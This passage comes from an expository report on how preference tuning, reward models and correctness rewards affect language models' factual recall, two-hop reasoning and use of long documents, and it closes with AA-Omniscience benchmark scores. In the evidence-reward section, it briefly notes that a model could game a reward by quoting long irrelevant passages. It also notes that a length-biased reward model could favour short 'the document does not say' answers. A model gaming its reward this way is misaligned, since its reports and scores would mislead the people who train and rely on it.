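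For Llama 3, much of that gain came from questions with false premises. With CPO, accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 92% when the training included atomic preferences. Scores on open-ended topics fell with all five methods. Answering a false-premise question requires a skill close to judging whether a statement is true, so the atomic preferences may have trained that skill directly instead of making accuracy transfer more widely.

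### Transfer from a wider range of topics

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found better transfer, this time to biographies. Their method is a version of DPO that ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions covering 2,682 topics, then tested it on 183 biographies outside the training set.

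| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5 |

The trained model's FActScore came close to that of a model almost nine times its size, but it did so by writing less. It made half as many false claims as before training and over a quarter fewer true ones, while the larger model made almost twice as many true claims. The training seems to have carried over mostly as a tendency to leave out doubtful claims.

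Training on a wider range of topics gave better scores. On new questions of the same type as the training data, a model trained on one question on each of 2,682 topics scored 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics and 49.2% for the untrained model. Training on the topics closest to the test topics, as measured by the model's own representations, gave 73.4%, and training on the most distant ones still gave 68.9%. A narrow range of topics may partly explain the poor transfer in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained only on biographies of celebrities. However, these scores come from the same system that labelled the training data. When Gu and colleagues measured the full method's results on these questions with FActScore instead, the improvement was smaller, from 19.4 to 25.6.

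They also argue that the training changed what the model had stored. When they sampled 256 answers to each question and kept the most accurate, the trained model still scored 94%, compared with 81% for the original. They reason that the gap should have closed if training had only made good answers more likely. But the score is the share of correct sentences, so a model that had learned to leave out doubtful claims would also stay ahead.

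A third experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), measured helpfulness rather than accuracy. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers and preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested it on a cooking forum. After DPO, a judge model preferred its answers to human-written ones for 64% of the engineering questions, up from 55% for the base model. For cooking questions, the share rose from 61% to 62%. In a separate test on summarising, using a larger model to write preferred summaries for the new domain often helped more than changing the preference method, but it made the summaries much less varied.

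### Reward models in unfamiliar fields

In RLHF, the reward model may also have to score answers outside its training data, such as one about maritime law when its raters only compared answers about cooking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model that picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time on familiar data. When the researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, accuracy fell to 65.7%. The survey also cites evidence that the implicit reward in a DPO-trained model transfers worse than a separate reward model, losing up to 7% more accuracy on answers written by a different language model.

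Newer training methods help a little. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist reward models in three domains and combines them into one. On a chat test outside those domains, the combined model scored 61.0%, up from 59.4% before training. On one test of creative writing, it did worse than a model trained on all three domains at once. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on 27,000 examples, with an emphasis on long answers that require a lot of knowledge, beat several others on unfamiliar tests.

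A reward model transfers to new domains more easily when it is given a reference answer. Comparing an answer about maritime law with a reference takes much less legal knowledge than judging the answer without one. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter reward model of this kind, which outputs 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. On two question sets from outside its training data, it produced better language models than a reward based on fixed matching rules.

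### Do correctness rewards transfer better?

Gains in recall can carry over to questions outside the training domain when they are similar to the training questions. In the 2026 experiment by Yang, Zang and colleagues, gains carried over between sets of short factual questions, apart from SimpleQA.

Transfer between different kinds of task is less reliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles and tested them on mathematics and programming. After training on one set of puzzles, mathematics results depended heavily on the reward scheme. One scheme lowered the MATH-500 score from 56.4 to 41.8, while another gave the best results of those tested. With a different set of puzzles, most schemes made the model worse at programming. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee a general improvement, even when the labels are right.

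### A question that needs two facts

The question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900?" combines chemistry and literature. Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the 1937 prize. A model can fail because it doesn't recall the atomic number or the winner, or because it can recall both facts separately but can't use the first to look up the second.

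If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently, it can answer at most 81% of questions that require two facts, even if it always combines them correctly.

Mistakes in the first step are also hard for raters to notice. A model that confuses rubidium with strontium, element 38, will answer Pearl Buck, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1938. A rater who sees only the names given in two answers must work through both steps to choose between them. If the model writes "rubidium is element 38", a chemist can reject the answer without knowing about literature.

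### Joining facts without writing them down

In these tests, researchers often prevent the model from writing out its reasoning, to see whether it can combine facts internally. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether this wording made the model internally recall the singer, Stevie Wonder. They then tested whether strengthening that recall made the model use what it had stored about his mother. The evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second. For some types of relation, the model seemed to use both steps in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

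When a question combines real facts, a model may have read the complete answer somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included questions that combined such facts for 450 couples, with both immediate answers and written reasoning. They then tested the models on 243 other couples by asking where a person's spouse was born.

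The models had learned the separate facts for these couples and usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Training that stored the first fact in earlier layers of the network than the second, so that the model could look them up in order, didn't help.

The models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the language's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65%. But it answered only about 20% of the questions that required both, less than a third of what its recall would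 allow.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a small transformer on invented facts and on questions that joined two facts, but used only some of the facts in the joined questions. The model learned to answer new joined questions if the second fact had appeared in joined questions during training. It failed if it had seen the second fact only in isolation, even though it could recall that fact when asked directly. The first fact could be of either kind.

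By the fifth of its eight layers, the model had usually identified the linking item, such as Hay in the earlier example. But for single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer by that point, so the upper layers had learned only to turn it into output, not to use the linking item to look up another fact. When the researchers ran the same four layers twice, the second pass could look up facts the same way as the first, and the model succeeded with both groups.

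This asymmetry fits the results of Balesni and colleagues, in which an invented fact worked as the first step when the second was real. Pretraining text probably mentions the creator of Scala in many contexts. The asymmetry also suggests that a rare fact is hardest to use as the second step if the model has seen it only in isolation. However, the small transformer learned only symbols, so the explanation may not fully hold for large models.

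### Newer models

Greenblatt (2026) wrote the rubidium question and many others like it for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. A model that always gave the most common answer would score under 5%. The table shows how often models answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
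| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question to give the model more computation. This raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged it and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated its score. Developers have since released stronger models, and the trend suggests that these models would do better.

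These models were much better at adding two recalled facts together than at using one fact to look up another. On questions such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86%. On questions about which element's atomic number equalled such a sum, they scored 36% and 7%. Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-step and three-step questions when Greenblatt included a table of the facts for each step in the prompt and repeated the problem and tables. It could therefore follow the links well when it didn't have to recall the facts.

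Smaller models have trouble even with facts in the prompt. In a November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt listed three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years. The model then had to give one of those other people's birth years. A random guess would be right a third of the time. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

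### What feedback could change

When a model writes down the intermediate step, a question that combines two facts becomes two ordinary questions. Once the model has written "37", it can recall the 1937 prize as if the user had asked about it directly. Current reasoning models normally write before they answer, so a failure to combine facts without writing out the steps matters less to their users than a failure to recall the separate facts.

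Training can teach a model to write out these steps. When Balesni and colleagues left written reasoning out of the training data, the models still recalled the separate facts but became much worse at combining them in writing. Correctness rewards may also help, though the evidence is slight. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, the model improved much less on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to require several facts, than on TriviaQA.

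No published study seems to isolate the effect of preference tuning on questions that join facts from different fields. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in pretraining, size and every later stage of training, so we can't attribute the improvement between them to preference tuning. Preference tuning isn't needed to explain the failures, because they also occurred in the small transformer, which had none, and in the models in *Physics of Language Models*, which had only been pretrained.

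## Finding and using facts in long documents

When a tenant gives a model a ninety-page lease and asks for the notice period, the text needed to answer is in the prompt, so a gap in the model's stored knowledge can't explain a wrong reply. The model has to find the notice clause and distinguish it from similar clauses. If the lease has no such clause, the model should say that the lease doesn't specify a notice period.

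Feedback could help a model find and use facts in long documents, because the facts it needs are already in the text. But a person or a program has to check each answer against the document, which may be ninety pages long.

### The position of the fact

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can use a fact equally well wherever it appears. For each of 2,655 real Google searches, the researchers gave the models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all, and in two comparison conditions.

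| Model | No passages | Right passage alone | Right passage first of 20 | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% |

Most of these models were more accurate when the right passage was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with the right passage in the middle than with no passages. Versions of the same models that accept longer inputs did no better on inputs short enough for both versions.

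"Lost in the Middle" is best known for showing that a model's score depends on where the passage containing the answer appears, but for some models, adding other passages lowered the score more. MPT-30B-Instruct lost about 26 points when the researchers added 19 passages to the one containing the answer, even with that passage in its best position. Moving that passage changed the score by less than five points. Claude 1.3 shows the same pattern. Position clearly had the larger effect only for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

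Part of the position effect may arise because most language models process text from start to finish, so they process the passages before they reach a question at the end. Liu and colleagues tested this with lists of paired random codes, where the model was given one code and had to return its partner. With 300 pairs, the long-window version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored as low as 45.6%, depending on the pair's position, but it made no mistakes when the question came both before and after the list. Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, where the model had to work out which passage answered the question rather than just match a code.

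### Base models and tuned models

Instruction-tuning examples often put the instruction at the start of the prompt, so Liu and colleagues suspected that tuning might teach models to favour the start. They compared MPT-30B before and after supervised instruction tuning. Both versions had a U-shaped accuracy curve, doing best when the relevant information was near the start or end of the input. Tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4 and raised accuracy at every position.

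They also tested three sizes of Llama 2, each as a base model and as a chat model that Meta had tuned with supervised examples and RLHF. Both versions of the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, mainly favoured the end of the input. Tuning reduced the gap from 20 points to 10 in the 13-billion-parameter model but barely changed it in the 70-billion-parameter model. Tuning also greatly improved the Llama models' overall accuracy on the task.

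These comparisons are good evidence that RLHF does not cause the position effect, which was already there after pretraining. They don't show whether RLHF reduces the effect, because the Llama chat models were trained with both supervised examples and RLHF, and the results for MPT suggest that supervised examples alone can reduce it.

*Lost in the Middle* identified a specific weakness that developers could train against. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed that models neglect the middle of long texts because long-context training seldom makes clear that any part of the text can matter. Each of its training questions depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens, located anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This training largely removed the weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model, without any preference data.

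### Longer inputs and newer models

Models don't always show the U-shaped pattern of using facts at the start and end of an input better than those in the middle. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often used a fact in the middle better than one at the start.

Recent models still use long documents unreliably. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three lost accuracy as inputs grew, and they made the least use of evidence near the middle of texts between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens long. Jev only picks an option, so its errors can't come from difficulty writing the answer. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so it doesn't show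 how large the effect is in those models.

Newer models can lose much less accuracy on long inputs than older ones. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, give results for several models on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long inputs:

| Model | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.9% | 54.5% | 47.2% |
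| Qwen3 8B, with thinking | 86.5% | 84.0% | 81.8% |

The Qwen3 model is a ninth the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, but it lost less than 5 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while each of the older models lost around 20. The models differ in pretraining and tuning as well as in whether they think before answering, so the table doesn't show what caused the gap.

### Similar passages and different words

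In a common test of long inputs, called needle in a haystack, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent models have largely mastered the basic version. This version is easy because the hidden sentence looks out of place and the question usually repeats some of its words.

Models have more trouble when the question and the text use different words. Xu and colleagues built training questions of this kind. In one, the text says "Alice loves the texture of salmon", and the question asks who enjoys eating fish. Other sentences mention people who like particular vegetables, so looking for any statement about food isn't enough. Similarly, the tenant might ask how much warning to give before moving out, while the lease says that either party may "determine this agreement" in writing three months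 ahead.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. In another of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the model is given many short conversations joined together, several of them on the same topic, and has to find the third one on that topic. This requires finding every candidate and keeping count. A lease might similarly have separate notice periods for the tenant, the landlord and a sale of the building, all in similar language. In the 2023 experiments, replacing the closely related passages with random ones from Wikipedia improved every model's accuracy, but the models still had trouble using the whole input, so similar passages explain only part of the difficulty.

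Some answers also depend on several parts of a document, and the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of parts, as it does when a model has to recall several facts. If a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each passage, it will find all five passages that a question requires only 59% of the time. Retrieving more text may help only slightly. When Liu and colleagues gave models 50 search results instead of 20, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by about 1.5 points and Claude 1.3 by about 1, although the larger set was more likely to include the answer.

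### Documents without the answer

Every prompt in the main *Lost in the Middle* experiment contained the answer, but a real document may not. If a lease doesn't mention pets, a model trained on many other leases can easily produce a plausible pet clause.

A model must be good at finding the clauses that are in a document to report correctly that one is missing. Suppose a tenant asks 100 questions about a lease, the lease answers half of them, and the model misses 20% of those answers. If it reports every failed search as a missing clause, it will do so 60 times and be wrong 10 times. Training it to say when a document has no answer would stop it from inventing clauses but would not correct those 10 mistakes.

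Claims that a clause is missing are also hard for raters to check. If a model cites clause 61, a rater can check it in a minute, but to check that the lease says nothing about pets, the rater has to go through the whole document.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a benchmark for reward models that must judge answers to legal questions based on retrieved text, some of it misleading. The paper also warns that a common way of calculating a reward, adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, can favour shorter answers. "The document does not say" is usually a short answer, so a reward model could score it higher because of its length rather than its accuracy.

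### Few long comparisons

At 250 words a minute, reading a 50,000-word document takes more than three hours. If each of the about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data had included a document of that length, reading them all once would have taken 110,000 hours. Wen and colleagues found that raters who skim are easy to mislead, even with passages a tenth as long.

Meta trained Llama 3 to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Supervised tuning on short examples alone badly damaged the long-context abilities that the model had gained in pretraining, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls human annotation of long examples "largely impractical". Meta therefore had earlier versions of Llama 3 write them. For question answering, the earlier model wrote a question and answer from a section of about 8,000 tokens, and the new model trained on the same question with the whole document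 as input. A mixture with only 0.1% long examples gave the best results on both short-context and long-context tests.

Meta used only short inputs for DPO and reports that this did not harm long-context performance as long as the supervised model was already good at long tasks. It suggests the reason is that DPO took fewer training steps than supervised tuning. Preference tuning on short text can therefore leave long-document skills intact, at least when the training is as light as Meta's. But Meta doesn't claim that DPO improved those skills, and comparisons on short text give no direct feedback on whether a model found the right clause in a long document. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) notes that most long-context training still relies on supervised examples generated by models.

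### Reward models on long inputs

A reward model could replace the human reader if it could judge answers about long documents. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test this ability. They took questions with known answers from existing long-context datasets, collected answers from various models, and ranked those answers with automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference summary. The reward model then had to pick the better of two answers.

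In a first test on questions about a single document, one reward model with 70 billion parameters was right nearly every time when the input was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four models tested scored below 50%, which is what random choice would give. A larger test, covering more models and tasks, gave more varied results:

| Reward model | 4K tokens | 16K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
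|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 41.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained by Tang and colleagues | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Tossing a coin would score 50%, so poor judgement alone can't produce a score of zero. Tang and colleagues found that many models stopped giving their verdict in the required format when the input was long. Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the longest inputs than on the shortest, perhaps because the longest examples were easier to judge. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that many reward models fail on long inputs, but not that judgement always gets worse with length.

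Tang and colleagues improved their models with an efficient way to create training labels. They cut each document down to the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then restored the rest of the text. The reward model learned to make the same judgments from the full document.

By late 2026, stronger judges did better on a sample of these tasks, with inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 picked the better answer about 82% of the time, Anthropic's Opus 72%, and the small specialised model Kev-4B 62.5%. GPT-5.6 lost only about a percentage point when it answered without reasoning. The sample had only 17 questions at the longest length, and the answer key, which was based on automatic measures, may have some pairs in the wrong order.

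Under the odds rule with β = 0.2, even a judge that is right 62.5% of the time would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 13, provided it has the same chance of being right on every pair. If it consistently misjudges one kind of question, such as those whose answer is in the middle of the document, training will make the model worse at those questions.

### Checking the answer piece by piece

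Splitting the check into smaller tasks can make a judge more reliable. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, used the language model GLM-4 to give each answer four scores from 0 to 10 and averaged them:

- Helpfulness and logic each need only the question and the answer.
- For faithfulness, GLM-4 splits the answer into statements. A search system finds the five passages most relevant to each statement, and GLM-4 decides whether they support it fully, partly or not at all.
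- For completeness, GLM-4 goes through the document in sections of about 4,000 tokens and extracts whatever bears on the question. It then checks whether the answer covers it.

LongReward agreed with the human choice on 66.2% of 464 pairs of answers. A reward model that received only the question and the answers agreed on 58.3%. GLM-4 agreed on 57.1% when it received the whole document and simply chose between the two answers, so having the document didn't help until the researchers broke up the task, as they did in LongReward.

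The researchers then sampled ten answers to each training question and used the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. The training documents were 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long. GPT-4o rated the results on long-document tasks:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| DPO, pairs chosen without the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| DPO, a larger model's answers preferred to the model's own | 56.2 | 60.5 |
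| DPO, pairs chosen by LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward improved on supervised tuning by 4.9 points for Llama and 5.5 points for GLM-4 9B. Some of that gain doesn't depend on checking the document. A reward model that ignored the document produced 3.3 of the 5.5 points for GLM-4 9B, but only 1.2 of the 4.9 for Llama.

The answers made many more claims but were only slightly more accurate. Llama's average number of claims per answer rose from 21.8 to 32.9, and the share that the document supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. Each answer therefore had about 10 more supported claims, but unsupported claims also rose slightly, from about 1.8 to 2.3. The completeness score probably explains the extra length. Models usually made fewer claims with the all-or-nothing reward that Wang and colleagues used for grounded long answers.

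Two of the LongReward researchers also compared the two Llama versions' answers to 50 questions without knowing which version had produced each answer. They preferred the LongReward version 54% of the time and the supervised version 8%, and rated the rest as ties.

Varying the length of the input can also produce preference pairs, without a rater having to read the document. In *LongPO* (2025), a model answers the same request twice, once from a short relevant extract and once from the full text, and training favours the answer based on the extract. Ordinary DPO on these pairs made the model worse at short tasks. LongPO adds a constraint that ties the model's answers on the long input to the original model's answers on the short one. It preserved short-task performance and beat both ordinary DPO and supervised tuning by 10 to more than 20 points on a range of long tasks. Because both DPO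 methods used the same pairs, the constraint explains LongPO's advantage over ordinary DPO.

### Penalties for particular errors

Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, used a more specific reward at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their system answers questions about what people have viewed or clicked on, from histories that can contain more than 1,000 items. To save computing power, one part of the system compresses each item's description into a few vectors, and a language model answers from those. During reinforcement learning, a reward model compared each answer with the original descriptions:

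reward = bonus for completeness − sum of the weights of the errors found

The researchers set the weights according to how much each error harms the user. They then tested the system on 1,000 open-ended questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and had people check a subset. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Weight in the reward | Change, GPT-5.5 as judge | Change, human raters |
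|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.45 | −29.0 | −28.4 |
| Wrong date | 0.24 | −8.5 | −8.1 |
| Faulty reasoning | 0.24 | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| Denying something that is in the text | 0.07 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Fully correct answers | none | +34.0 | +33.0 |

The share of answers with fabricated content fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. About 91.5% of answers were complete, almost the same as before, so the model hadn't simply learned to say less. The only error that became more common was the one with the smallest penalty. A system for checking contracts would probably need a different balance of penalties, because telling a tenant that a lease has no break clause when it has one can be as harmful as inventing one.

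The improvement would probably be smaller for ordinary documents. Compression discards detail, which makes a model more likely to guess, and few current assistants would invent something in a third of their answers about an uncompressed text.

### Correctness rewards for finding evidence

Chen and colleagues argue that a correctness reward for the final answer works poorly on long documents because it arrives only after the model has found all the evidence. They treat the document as a set of passages and prove a limit on how strongly the answer reward can teach a model to select any one of them:

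training signal ≤ p × (1 − p) × g × q

Here p is the probability that the model selects the passage, and g is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward. The last factor, q, is the probability that the model has also selected the other passages that make this one useful.

Suppose a question needs four passages and the model selects each one 10% of the time, independently. For any one passage, the chance that the model has selected the other three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With g = 1, the signal is at most 0.00009. If the model also earned a point for each correct passage, regardless of its final answer, that would add p × (1 − p), or 0.09, which is a thousand times larger.

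In the LongRLVR method, the model lists the passages it is relying on before it answers, and a program scores the list by comparing it with the correct one. Listing irrelevant passages lowers the score, which discourages the model from listing the whole document. The model receives a tenth of this score whatever its answer, and the rest only if the answer is right. A larger model wrote the 46,000 training questions and identified the evidence for each, so no person had to read the documents.

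When rewarded only for its answer, the model soon stopped getting better at finding passages during training, but it kept improving with the added reward. Chen and colleagues report that their method beat the answer-only reward on every model and benchmark they tried, and that one 14-billion-parameter model's RULER-QA score rose from 73.2 to 88.9.

Models may be able to exploit rewards for evidence. *LongR* (2026), which uses a similar reward, considers the risk that a model will copy long irrelevant passages to earn more reward. In one of its tests, irrelevant quotations earned some reward, but the reward still ranked quotations according to the question.

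Xu and colleagues got good results by rewarding models only for their answers. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 questions that involved finding facts, combining evidence or solving mathematics problems whose numbers were scattered through a long text. The models' average scores on seven long-context benchmarks rose by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points. Adding a judge's score for the model's reasoning to the reward lowered the average, but the judge had no list of the correct passages, so this didn't test Chen and colleagues' reward.

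The choice of questions may explain much of the apparent disagreement. Xu and colleagues had a model attempt each question four times and kept only the questions it got right sometimes but not always. That removed the questions on which the model almost never finds all the evidence, where the theorem predicts the weakest signal. Chen and colleagues removed only the easy questions. Xu and colleagues also gave partial credit for each correct word in the answer on most of their questions. A reward for the answer alone may therefore be enough when the model already succeeds some of the time, while harder questions need a reward for each passage found.

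Better evidence-finding also explains only part of the gain. Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of their smallest model, each on one type of question. The scattered mathematics problems produced the largest average improvement, slightly more than the questions about finding facts or combining evidence.

The benefit extended to documents longer than the training inputs, which had at most 64,000 tokens, but it shrank. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, the smallest model gained 8.6 points for documents up to 64,000 tokens, 6.9 for those up to 256,000 and 2.1 for those over 512,000. The test cut inputs off at 230,000 tokens, so the model never received the longest documents in full, which may explain some of the decline.

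### Trouble with length or missing feedback

Testing the model on the relevant passage alone can help separate the two causes. If the tenant's model gives the wrong notice period when the prompt contains only clause 61, the length of the lease isn't the cause. If it answers correctly from the clause but not from the full lease, it is failing to find the clause or to ignore the clauses around it. In the 2023 experiments, models answered 76% to 88% of questions correctly from the right passage alone, and most lost more than 20 percentage points when that passage was in the worst position among 20. That loss comes from how models handle longer inputs. Base models show it too, so preference tuning didn't create it, although later training can reduce it.

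Fabrication responds more directly to feedback. In the KuaFu experiment, the part of the system that compressed the histories stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the language model had the same information before and after. Penalizing fabrication still removed most of it. Similarly, a model trained with LongReward included more of the document's contents once its score depended on completeness.

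These successful methods used a known answer, an annotated passage, a short extract or a judge that checked one piece at a time. None depended on people comparing answers to whole documents. For long documents, ordinary preference data is weak mainly because an informed judgement takes so much work.

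## Measurements on released models

Most of the training experiments above used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models people use in late 2026 are much stronger, and several public benchmarks measure how often they get facts right, get them wrong or decline to answer. These scores help people choose a model, but they are weak evidence about the effects of RLHF, because developers train released models in several stages and rarely publish results for each one.

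### How AA-Omniscience works

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult short questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six subjects: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined group of science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

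The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Models answer each question once, without search or other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

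The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis (2025) justifies this penalty with the same argument about guessing that Kalai and colleagues make.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. On its results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines it as

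incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, among the questions it did not get right. Suppose a model answers 45 out of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Of the 55 questions it misses, it gives a wrong answer to about 2 and abstains or answers in part on the other 53. A model that answers 90 correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 5 wrong answers. Its rate is about twelve times as high, but it makes only about twice as many errors.

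The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Its rate is 57%, because it answered 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 60%, or 12 of 20. In its Intelligence Index, an overall measure of ability, the firm gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. By that formula, the extra right answer would slightly lower the model's total.

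### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, when run at maximum thinking effort. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, though it could be between 51% and 63% because the published figures are rounded.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Artificial Analysis lists three settings of Fable 5.2 with the top three main scores, the lowest of which is 64. Argon's main score can't be higher than 64, so it answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Its 4% hallucination rate means it gives a wrong answer to fewer than 5 questions in 100, whatever its exact accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three for the main score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

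Which kind of model is better depends on how serious an error is. The table compares Fable 5.2 with the cautious model from the first example, which gets 45 out of 100 questions right and 2.3 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 45 |
| 1 | 67 | 43 |
| 3 | 43 | 38 |
| 9 | −29 | 24 |

The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 3.5. A penalty of that size suits a user who wants an answer only when the model is at least 78% likely to be right. The comparison assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.

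A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it abstains on nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than 2 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. On the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. The WikiProfile results showed that models of that size encode few rare facts, so most of their responses that aren't correct must be abstentions or partial answers.

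The best scores have risen quickly. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models got more questions right than wrong. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the first version, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*. The firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions, saying most models score lower on the second because it leaves out easy questions that were in the first.

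The second version has both public and private questions. Across 86 models tested at its launch, scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of 0.2 points. The public questions are therefore a fair sample of the test, but the comparison can't show whether later models will score higher on the public questions if their training data includes them.

### Similar ability, different habits

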